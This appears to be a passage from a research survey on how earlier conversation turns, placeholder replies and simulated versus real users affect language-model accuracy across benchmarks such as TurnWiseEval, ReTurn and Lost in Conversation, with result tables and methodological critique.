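| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.3 | 52.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 47.1 | 55.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 7.9 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 53.8 | 48.2 | 57.0 |

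Replacing the models' earlier replies with "Noted." helped four of the six models, but Kimi-VL-A3B's score fell from 20.8% to 7.9%. It answered "Noted." again on 2,126 of the 3,218 questions. Deleting its earlier replies instead raised its score to 27.1%, so its own replies had hurt its performance, and the supposedly neutral replacements hurt it more.

DeepSeek's loss in the text study could have the same cause. Kimi copied the placeholder even though Suresh and colleagues ended the last message with a request for the model's best answer. In the text study, the last message may be only another fact, such as how fast the snowballs melt, which makes "Acknowledged" an even more natural reply. Counting how many of DeepSeek's new answers were only acknowledgments would test this.

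The video test gives further evidence that length is not the main problem. Earlier replies made up only about 1% of the prompt in the five open models, because video frames took up most of it. When Suresh and colleagues cut each reply down to the answer it contained, scores changed by no more than 1.6 points in either direction. The short answers alone seem to lower scores nearly as much as the full replies do. Putting a wrong answer in every earlier reply lowered scores by 2.2 to 28.9 points compared with the normal conversation.

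Of these experiments, the packed transcript comes closest to testing format alone, because both layouts use history from the same recorded conversation. Packing the history changed the score by at most 1.3 points for four models, and raised it by 6.7 points for InternVL3.5-14B and 3.3 for Kimi-VL-A3B. The advantage of native format in the tool-calling tests therefore doesn't carry over to this task. In those tests, the model had to write new calls after every change of layout, whereas here it wrote only the final answer.

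Other studies found larger effects than the average of 0.027. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on 48 maths problems given in pieces, with and without the models' earlier replies. Deleting the replies raised the success rate from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout improved from 85% to 96%, but with so few problems this could be chance.

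The instructions in that test probably made the replies more harmful. They required the model to end every message with either a final answer or a note that it needed more information. Mistral-7B often still asked for more information at the last turn, when it already had everything. Like Kimi with "Noted.", it may have been repeating its earlier replies. Deleting replies also shortens the history and moves the user's messages closer together, so Şenol does not attribute the whole difference to what the replies contained.

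Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to each possible next token after a SHARDED conversation with those it gave after the complete request. Replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length brought the two sets of probabilities closer together. This shows that the replies affected the model even after it had received all the facts, but not that replacing them made more answers correct. In a separate test, the team gave the model complete maths problems with a wrong solution inserted as an earlier assistant message, and its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%.

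### The user does not react to the new replies

The replay by Li and colleagues reuses messages that the simulated user chose and worded after reading the model's actual replies. For example, if the model asked whether any snowballs melt and the user answered that 2 melt every 15 minutes, the replay keeps the answer but removes the question.

A real user would have reacted differently to "Acknowledged" than to the model's original reply. Someone who asks how long it will take to make 60 snowballs and gets only an acknowledgment would probably ask again or give up, while someone who gets a wrong answer may correct it, which could help the model or waste a turn. Li and colleagues point out that their results therefore apply only to the recorded messages. The results measure how the text of earlier replies affects the last answer, not how well a conversation would have gone if the model had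 said less.

The clues in the video test came in a fixed order and did not depend on the replies, so removing a reply could not leave a clue without its question. Removing replies is more of a problem in recorded conversations with real people, who often refer directly to the model's text, for example by asking it to shorten the second paragraph. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) applies a similar test to such conversations by leaving out the model's replies.

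## The same final question asked alone or after earlier turns

When the last message of a dialogue is a complete question, a tester can also ask it alone. Unlike in the tests by Laban and colleagues, no information arrives late, so any systematic difference between the two answers comes from the presence of earlier turns.

*MT-Eval* (2024), an early comparison of this kind, tested 11 models on 1,170 queries from multi-turn dialogues and on a single-turn version of each query. Most models did significantly worse in the dialogues, and a model's general ability did not predict how much its performance dropped. The main factors were the distance between a query and the earlier text it depended on, and errors carried over from earlier replies. Many of the queries depended on the dialogue, so the drop combined the effect of having a history with the difficulty of finding the relevant information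 in it. The tested models are several generations old, and newer ones score too close to the top of the benchmark to show much of a gap.

### Related questions before the last one

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) introduce TurnWiseEval, a benchmark in which the final question never depends on the earlier turns. They took the final questions from AlpacaEval, a single-turn test of open-ended instructions, and added other self-contained requests on the same topic before each one, for up to eight user turns in total. In one conversation, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports history, then tells the model to describe the final seconds of a championship game as a commentator would.

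An older GPT-4 model wrote the replies to the earlier questions, so all tested models get the same history and write only the last answer. The longest conversation has about 4,700 tokens, so difficulties with very long inputs don't affect the results.

GPT-4.1 acts as the judge and picks the better of two answers. If H is the history, u the last question and G(u) the GPT-4 model's answer to that question alone, the scores are

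AlpacaEval = how often M(u) beats G(u)

Absolute = how often M(H, u) beats G(u)

Self = how often M(H, u) beats M(u)

The Self score compares the answer a model gives with the history to the answer it gives without the history. If the history makes no difference, both answers are equally likely to win and the score is 50%, whether the model is weak or strong. A score below 50% means the judge usually prefers the answer given without the history.

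| Model | Self | AlpacaEval | Absolute | Absolute predicted from the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 41.1 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | 88.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9 | 42.2 | 36.8 | 31.7 |
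| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 18.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | 60.1 | 52.4 | 43.7 |

Nine of the ten models score below 50, but not all of these differences are reliable. If TurnWiseEval uses all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, chance alone can move a score by about 3.5 points in either direction, so the history may not affect the two Qwen models and GPT-5.2. The other seven are at least eight points below 50, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance. A larger model doesn't seem to help, since the larger model has the lower Self score in all three open families.

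### How much of the gap comes from the judge

Language-model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. The AlpacaEval and Absolute scores include a statistical correction for length, but the Self score does not. If a model writes less after a dialogue than when asked directly, its Self score will fall even if the shorter answer is just as good.

A rough calculation shows whether the scores agree. Suppose that the odds of winning multiply, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests between pairs. Then

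odds of Absolute = odds of AlpacaEval × odds of Self

For GPT-5 Nano, this gives 68.0/32.0 × 41.1/58.9 ≈ 1.48, or a win rate of 59.7%, while its actual Absolute score is 68.2. The last column of the table shows this prediction for every model. For six of the seven models with low Self scores, the prediction is 4 to 9 points too low, so the history seems to do less harm once the scores take length into account. The exception is GPT-5 Chat, whose predicted and actual scores nearly match, which makes it the clearest case of a strong model that gives worse answers after a dialogue.

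Graf and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so length is only the most likely explanation. Another possibility is that the judge, whose template comes from AlpacaEval, is given the last question but not the earlier dialogue. An answer that sensibly leaves out something already said two turns earlier would then look incomplete.

The preset replies could also affect scores. In RMTBench, replies by a stronger model raised most scores, so the models might do worse after their own replies than after GPT-4's. Graf and colleagues tested this indirectly by having the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write the replies. The Self scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B changed by −2.0 to +0.3 points, and only the top two swapped places in the ranking. So reply quality made little difference for this model, but nobody ran the same check on the others.

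### Training data as a cause

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo family of models, and most of the chat examples in that data have a single turn. If this is why the models do worse in conversations, adding examples with more turns should help.

Graf and colleagues created such examples from real users' prompts. They had GPT-4.1 write either paraphrases of each prompt or questions related to it, placed these before the original prompt, and had GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B write the replies. They call this method TurnWiseData. Some experiments also include "self-talk" conversations, in which a language model plays the user as well and reacts to the replies.

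They added the new data during fine-tuning, when the model learns to reproduce sample answers, and during the later preference tuning, when it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, and MMLU consists of exam questions.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Self | Absolute | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
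| Fine-tuned, original | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| plus 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| plus 10,000 mixed conversations | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| plus the mixed conversations cut to one turn | 40.2 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Preference-tuned, no multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| plus 20,000 mixed conversations | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

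Training on 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations raised the fine-tuned model's Self score from 30.1 to 42.9. Its AlpacaEval score hardly changed, while its Absolute score more than doubled and almost reached the AlpacaEval score. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the model had simply seen too few conversations.

The version with one-turn examples weakens that conclusion. With the mixed conversations cut to a single turn, the Self score still rose to 40.2, a gain of 10.1 points compared with 11.8 for the full conversations, so most of the improvement did not require multi-turn examples. The new answers may have taught the model a fuller style that it also used in dialogues, which would raise the Self score. The full conversations mattered more for the length-corrected scores. The gap between AlpacaEval and Absolute shrank from 13.9 points to 8.6 with one-turn examples and to 4.9 with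 the full conversations.

The training examples also closely resemble the test, since both put related questions before a complete prompt. The gain could be smaller on conversations with a different structure.

Fine-tuning on the new data lowered the IFEval and MMLU scores by several points. Fine-tuning on the one-turn examples also lowered them, so the conversations themselves are probably not the cause. Graf and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning depends more on the quality of the model that writes the examples. Preference tuning almost entirely avoided the drop, so they recommend it.

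### Earlier turns about something else

In TurnWiseEval, the earlier questions are on the same topic as the last one. Other researchers have tested what happens when the user switches to an unrelated task.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave models six turns of one task with correct preset replies, then a question from a different task. Compared with asking the same abstract algebra questions alone, asking them after six news summaries reduced accuracy by 8% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-3.5, 19% for a small Llama 2 model and 23% for a small Mistral model. After six film reviews to classify as positive or negative, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9% but the Mistral model's rose by 12%. The algebra results varied widely between runs. When the models had to classify film reviews after other tasks, their accuracy changed by at most about 5%. Neither the difference between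 the two tasks nor the length of the earlier replies explained the losses well.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model 400 olympiad maths problems in three ways: alone, in the second turn after an unrelated problem, and together with another problem in one message. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

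| Model | Alone | Second turn | Two problems in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 71.0 | 52.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 82.5 | 67.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 72.8 | 65.0 |

All five models did worse in the second turn, but three of them lost two points or less, which could be chance. Every model did much worse when both problems were in one message. That version requires the model to solve both problems at once, so it is not a packed history, but it shows that separate turns can be easier.

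Models also reasoned less after an unrelated turn. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the five models wrote 58 to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the question came in the second turn than when it was asked alone. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the largest reduction but lost only 0.9 points, while Kimi K2 Thinking lost 8.4.

To find out what was missing from the reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues took another set of maths problems and located the first point at which Qwen3-32B stated an answer. In a conversation, the reasoning before that point was 5.5% shorter than for the same problems alone, and the reasoning after it, where the model checked its answer, was 21.1% shorter.

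To try to remedy this, the team also fine-tuned a small Olmo reasoning model on examples with irrelevant text or turns before the question. Before this training, the model used 2,671 reasoning tokens on a problem alone and 1,611 after 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. Afterwards, it used 2,869 and 2,606, so the history shortened its reasoning much less. But the history still lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.8%, compared with a fall from 94.5% to 89.1% before training. Unfamiliar input can therefore explain why the model stopped reasoning early, but longer reasoning did not make it as accurate as it was without the history.

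Losses can be much larger when a conversation moves from text to images. *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) tested four models with preset histories of correct answers. After five text-only turns, scores on image tasks were 19 to 43% lower than after five turns of the same image task. When the conversation moved from images to text, the loss was at most 8%.

The baseline for these figures already contains five correct examples of the task, rather than no history, so part of the loss comes from taking those examples away. The scoring also adds to the loss. When the expected answer to one image question was "yes", GPT-4.1-mini replied "Yes, the leaves are large" after exam questions, which did not match. Its answers to image questions averaged 1.69 words after other image questions and 3.69 after exam questions, so some of the drop reflects a change in style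 rather than errors in reading the image.

### When the last message depends on the history

In most conversations, the user does refer back to something earlier. *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReTurn, a benchmark that measures how much this lowers performance. The last message in a ReTurn conversation leaves out either the question or the clip (video or audio) that the model needs, so the model has to take it from an earlier turn. The single-turn version supplies both. Unlike in TurnWiseEval, the drop in score from the single-turn version to the conversation includes errors in finding the right part of the history, and the earlier replies are the model's own.

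Sun and colleagues distinguish four types of request. In two of them, the user asks a question about one clip, such as what color a cup is, then shows a second clip and asks it again. The request is called Reconfirm if the cup is the same color in both clips and Reground if the color is different. In the other two types, the user asks a new question about an earlier clip while showing another one. The new clip contains little that could be mistaken for the right answer in Retrieve, but it suggests a plausible wrong answer in Rebind.

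Sun and colleagues used 5,000 of the benchmark's 7,000 tasks for testing. The table gives the median accuracy of 13 models on open-ended questions, calculated from the published scores. Some models handle only video or only sound and were tested only on the tasks they could process.

| Request | Needed from the history | Asked directly | Two turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | question, same answer as before | 94.9 | 92.5 | 79.5 |
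| Reground | question, different answer | 94.9 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Retrieve | clip, weak competitor | 92.3 | 91.7 | 78.9 |
| Rebind | clip, strong competitor | 92.3 | 75.8 | 19.9 |

History lowers accuracy most when it contains two plausible answers. With two turns, models do almost as well on Reconfirm and Retrieve questions as on direct questions, but score more than 16 points lower on Rebind questions. With five turns, accuracy falls on all four types, and most models get fewer than a quarter of the Rebind questions right, though the best, Qwen3.7-Plus, gets 79.2% right. The longer conversations also differ in content from the shorter ones, so length may not explain the whole difference.

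The history sometimes helps slightly. Models beat their single-turn scores in 10 of the 52 combinations of model and request type in the two-turn conversations, and in three in the five-turn conversations. The largest gain was 2.4 points, on Reconfirm, where a model can repeat its earlier answer without looking at the new clip. It came from the Nemotron model, which Sun and colleagues ran on different software in the two conditions. No model gained on Rebind.

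Failure to recall the question explains only some of the errors. In Reground conversations, Qwen3-Omni could repeat the earlier question 96.8% of the time when asked to, but answered correctly only 81.8% of the time. Restating the question in the last message raised its accuracy to 95.2%. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, which recalled the question less often, the same change raised accuracy from 58.3% to 92.6%.

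Removing the model's old answer did not have this effect. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with neutral text, accuracy fell by 2.6 points for Qwen3-Omni and 13.1 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, and rose by 0.5 for MiniCPM-o 4.5. This is another case in which replacing an earlier reply can lower accuracy, even though the answer in that reply was no longer correct.

In Rebind, the wrong answers often come from the clip the user has just shown. Sun and colleagues replaced that clip with a different one and kept the rest of the conversation the same. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy barely changed, from 52.6% to 51.7%, but the share of its answers that matched the new clip rose from 0.1% to 36.5%. Without a competing clip, its accuracy on Rebind rose from 52.7% to 92.2%, although it also had less to process.

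A multiple-choice format can make the problem worse. Audio Flamingo 3 chose the right option 6.4% of the time in two-turn Reground conversations and 99.7% of the time when asked directly. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably repeating the letter it had chosen for the first clip. The last message in these conversations does not list the options again. In a smaller test with 128 Reground tasks, listing them there raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 57.8% to 99.2%, even without repeating the question.

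The drops in ReTurn do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues developed the tasks mainly with Qwen3-Omni and looked for questions that were easy to answer directly but sensitive to history. The size of the drops also depends on the automatic grading. With a second judge and simpler grading rules, the estimated drop shrank from 17.3 to 10.8 points for Qwen3-Omni and from 32.5 to 29.2 points for MiniCPM-o 4.5. All three models in that check still showed a drop.

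Training on similar conversations removed less than a fifth of the overall drop in accuracy. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on 1,018 examples from two-turn conversations, which raised its open-ended accuracy in conversations from 77.3% to 80.7% and left its single-turn accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy on five-turn conversations, which were not in the training data, rose by 4.4 points, but it reached only 26.2% on five-turn Rebind questions. A larger or more varied training set might do better, though these examples were already much closer to the test than ordinary chat data.

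## Recorded conversations with real users, replayed with and without their history

Researchers or language models wrote most of the user messages in the tests described so far, and real users may use a conversation differently. Researchers can check this with logs of real chats, by having a model answer a recorded message again with all, part or none of the earlier conversation. Sending only the last message often changes the answer. Removing only the assistant's earlier replies tends to lower quality somewhat, although it often helped in tests that split a request across several messages.

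### How often a request is spread over several turns

In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) analyzed the user messages in 8,133 English conversations. Of these conversations, 670 came from a private commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset for which recruited participants chatted with various models. A program searched each message for wording that signals one of nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a place, a correction or a request for evidence.

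If D₁, D₂ and so on are the kinds of detail in each message, and T is the number of the last one, then

earlier = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ D_(T−1)

left out = kinds in earlier that are not in D_T

added = kinds in D_T that are not in earlier

In the laptop dialogue, the student's last message leaves out the budget and adds a weight limit.

| What the last message does | Commercial | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a kind of detail given earlier | 50.3% | 44.8% |
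| Adds a new kind of detail | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Does both | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| Contains every kind found in the conversation (if there are any) | 26.1% | 26.2% |

The last user message left something out more often in longer conversations. This happened in 36.5% of commercial and 26.3% of PRISM conversations with two user messages, and in 72.2% and 71.0% of those with five or more.

The program detects wording, so it can't determine whether an earlier detail still matters. A budget from the first message may be irrelevant to the last question. The program also misses unusual phrasings. Tannenbaum found that the last message contained about 36% of the distinct words a user typed, but this is weak evidence of missing information, because chance predicts about 35% for messages of that length.

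In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the later user messages in 350 real conversations. It labeled 36.4% as new requests that make sense alone, 30.5% as follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example", and 33.1% as follow-ups without concrete feedback, such as "Reflect on your response". Together, the two studies suggest that tests ending in a standalone question, like TurnWiseEval, represent between a third and a half of the messages people send after their first.

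The Lost in Conversation test also differs from ordinary use in that each user message adds a piece of the request. In Tannenbaum's data, only about one follow-up in five added a new kind of detail. The true share is probably higher, since the program doesn't count a second detail of the same kind, but one new fact per message still looks unusual.

### The last message without the conversation

In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured how often a missing detail changes the answer. gpt-5.4-mini answered the last message of 180 real conversations with the complete conversation, with only that message, and with a summary of the earlier turns in at most 160 words. The model that wrote the summary did not see the last message, so it could not choose details based on their relevance to that message.

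A second model, gpt-5.5, read the conversation and the three answers under random labels. It judged whether the answers differed in a way that could change what the user does. It counted a different recommendation, a broken constraint that had been stated, the wrong kind of text, or a request for clarification instead of an answer, but ignored differences in tone, wording or amount of detail. It also scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it satisfied the request.

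Half of the 180 conversations came from the commercial collection and half from PRISM, but PRISM had 1,384 suitable conversations and the commercial collection only 544. Tannenbaum therefore weighted the results to match those numbers:

0.282 × 68.5% + 0.718 × 35.4% ≈ 44.7%

| Compared with the complete conversation | Answer differs, commercial | Answer differs, PRISM | Answer differs, weighted | Loss of satisfaction, weighted |
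|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last message alone | 68.5% | 35.4% | 44.7% | 0.49 |
| Last message with summary | 38.1% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 0.01 |

The 44.7% figure has a confidence interval from 33.8% to 56.1%, and it depends heavily on the mix of sources. Without the weights, it would be 53.3%. The commercial figure is nearly twice the PRISM one, so a developer can't learn much from either about a different group of users.

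The experiment also lacks a baseline for random variation. The model wrote one answer per version, and a model that reads the same conversation twice may recommend two different laptops. Some of the 44.7% is therefore random variation, and so, probably, is a good part of the 30.8%, because answers based on the summary satisfied the request just as well as those based on the complete conversation. Generating two answers from each complete conversation would measure this variation. The loss of 0.49 points is safer evidence, since random variation should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, whereas the complete conversation scored higher than the last message alone in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%.

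Tannenbaum sent every version as quoted text inside a longer instruction, so even the complete conversation was history packed into one prompt. The layout was similar in all three versions, so it can't explain the differences between them, but the effects could be larger or smaller if the conversations were sent as real multi-turn dialogue.

### Removing only the assistant's replies

Tannenbaum did not separate the user's earlier messages from the assistant's replies in the complete conversation, but Huang and colleagues did. They used 350 conversations of five to ten turns each from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Topics included coding, maths, science, business and creative writing.

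Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.2 and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered each user message from the second onward. Each model was tested in native format with five versions of the history: the complete history; the history with a one-sentence summary in place of each assistant reply; only the previous turn; all the user's messages, with the placeholder "[Response provided]" in place of each reply; and no history.

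GPT-5 compared each answer with the one based on the complete history and either picked the better one or declared a tie, judging quality and staying on topic separately. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

| History | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
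| Previous turn only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages with placeholders | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Huang and colleagues counted a shorter history as "comparable" if the confidence intervals of the two win rates overlapped or were at most ten points apart, so the win rates themselves could differ by more than ten points. Even by this loose standard, three of the four models gave worse answers when they could not see any of the replies.

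On 103 maths problems from Lost in Conversation, the same placeholders had the opposite effect and recovered part of the performance the models had lost. This is probably because the user's messages in the maths problems contain every fact the model needs, whereas people in real chats often refer to the model's earlier replies. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working."

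The results by type of message support this explanation. Huang and colleagues looked at Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the two models whose quality fell most with the placeholders. On new requests, both models did about equally well with and without the replies. On follow-ups, the replies helped, although the answer written without them won about 40% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Many follow-ups contain enough instruction for the model to start again from the user's earlier messages.

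A model can answer better without its earlier replies. In one conversation about novels with child narrators, Qwen3-4B wrongly included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. When the user then asked for an abstract of a different text, the model listed both books again, but not when placeholders replaced its earlier replies.

This is another example of context pollution, which a judge model found in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced all the earlier replies with random encyclopedia passages of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer found pollution in any of them. This rules out length as the sole cause, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge was checking for errors carried over from earlier replies and the unrelated passages gave the model little to carry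 over. The test did not measure whether the new answers were better.

The one-sentence summaries may also have succeeded for a technical reason. Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens, including its reasoning, and the judge often faulted its answers for stopping midway. Summaries shortened the four models' answers by about a quarter, which would have helped more of them fit. The token limit can't explain GPT-5.2's results, because that model ran with its default settings.

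Tannenbaum found that a short summary of the history preserves most of the answer quality, and so did Huang and colleagues. But Huang and colleagues' comparison can't detect a change of recommendation if both answers are equally good. A tester who wants to know which product a model recommends, or which source it cites, needs the complete history even if a summary leads to equally helpful answers.

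### The recorded user was talking to another model

In their main test, Huang and colleagues used the replies from the original logs, which most of the tested models had not written. WildChat's replies came from GPT-4 models, and ShareLM's from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The recorded conversation is therefore a preset history for the tested model, even though a real person took part in it.

In a second test, the tested model wrote all the replies itself, but the user's messages still responded to the original replies, which the model never saw. If the original assistant made a mistake and the user corrected it, the tested model receives a correction of something it didn't write. A replay therefore has to use either the recorded replies, which fit the user's messages, or the model's own, which may not.

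With the recorded replies, the DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models did better when they saw the complete history, but with their own replies they did better with placeholders. Models may be more easily misled by their own text. The change could also be explained by placeholders hiding replies that no longer fit the user's messages. The reversal was probably small. Elsewhere the paper describes the recorded-reply results for these two models as rough ties, and when the judge saw only final answers without the reasoning, the DeepSeek model again did slightly better with the complete history.

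Users in recorded conversations often react to the original model's mistakes. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users of tool-using AI systems explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions, and that 36.0% of these corrections came after the system had run a tool. A different model might not have made those errors, in which case its user would have written something else.

In *TurnFlow*, which used simulated rather than real users, replaying user messages from another model's conversation reversed about half of the verdicts on which the two models had differed. Chen, Li and colleagues found that only 3.6% changed when the messages came from the model's own earlier conversation. The average pass rate was only 1.5 points lower with replayed messages than with a user who reacted to the model, so a replay may give a reasonable average and still be wrong about individual conversations.

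Logs also contain only the conversations that people chose to continue. Someone who gets a perfect first answer may have no reason to write again, and someone who gets a useless one may leave or open a new chat, as Huang and colleagues saw in WildChat. They selected only conversations with at least five turns, which excluded both groups.

One way around these limits is to train a simulated user on a real person's messages, as Zhu and colleagues did for role-play. A judge model asked to pick the real person's message from a pair chose the trained simulator's 56% of the time, compared with 18% for an ordinary model told to play the user. But all the training conversations were with a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the simulators had no training data on how these people react to other models.

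### Tests with live participants

Live participants can react to what the tested model writes. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms and imagined having them at home. Most then chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website. Participants named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors set the correct answers for the ten scenarios.

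The same three models also received each full scenario in a single message. In a third version, a language model played the patient.

| Who completed the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

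People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

In the transcripts of conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of cases, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of these 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later. A simulated user in Lost in Conversation, by contrast, reveals everything by the end unless the model solves the task sooner.

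The second loss came after the model had replied. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose from them were not much more likely to be correct. A test that scores the model's replies can't detect this loss, however realistic its user messages are.

The simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten runs or in none, while real people's choices varied. How often the simulated patients named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

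The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so newer models might ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly. Participants were also acting out an illness, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully.

Adding people does not always lower the score. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning to answer with the help of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. When the models received the full questions directly, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, its lead shrank to nine points, or five if they had first tried the question themselves. People sometimes left out part of a question, which lowered both models' scores, but they also caught mistakes, and Llama made more of those. The correlation between a question's score with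 the model alone and its score when people used the model was only about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if people had made no difference.

The most recent of these studies, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compares real with simulated users. In it, 451 people completed 165 customer-service tasks with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, and then 31 models played the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. These simulators tended to provide more details at once and were less likely to complain. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

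Part of this gap may come from the scoring. An automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some of these conversations may have solved the problem in a way the check did not accept. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators useful for broad comparisons. They recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the models keep the same ranking.
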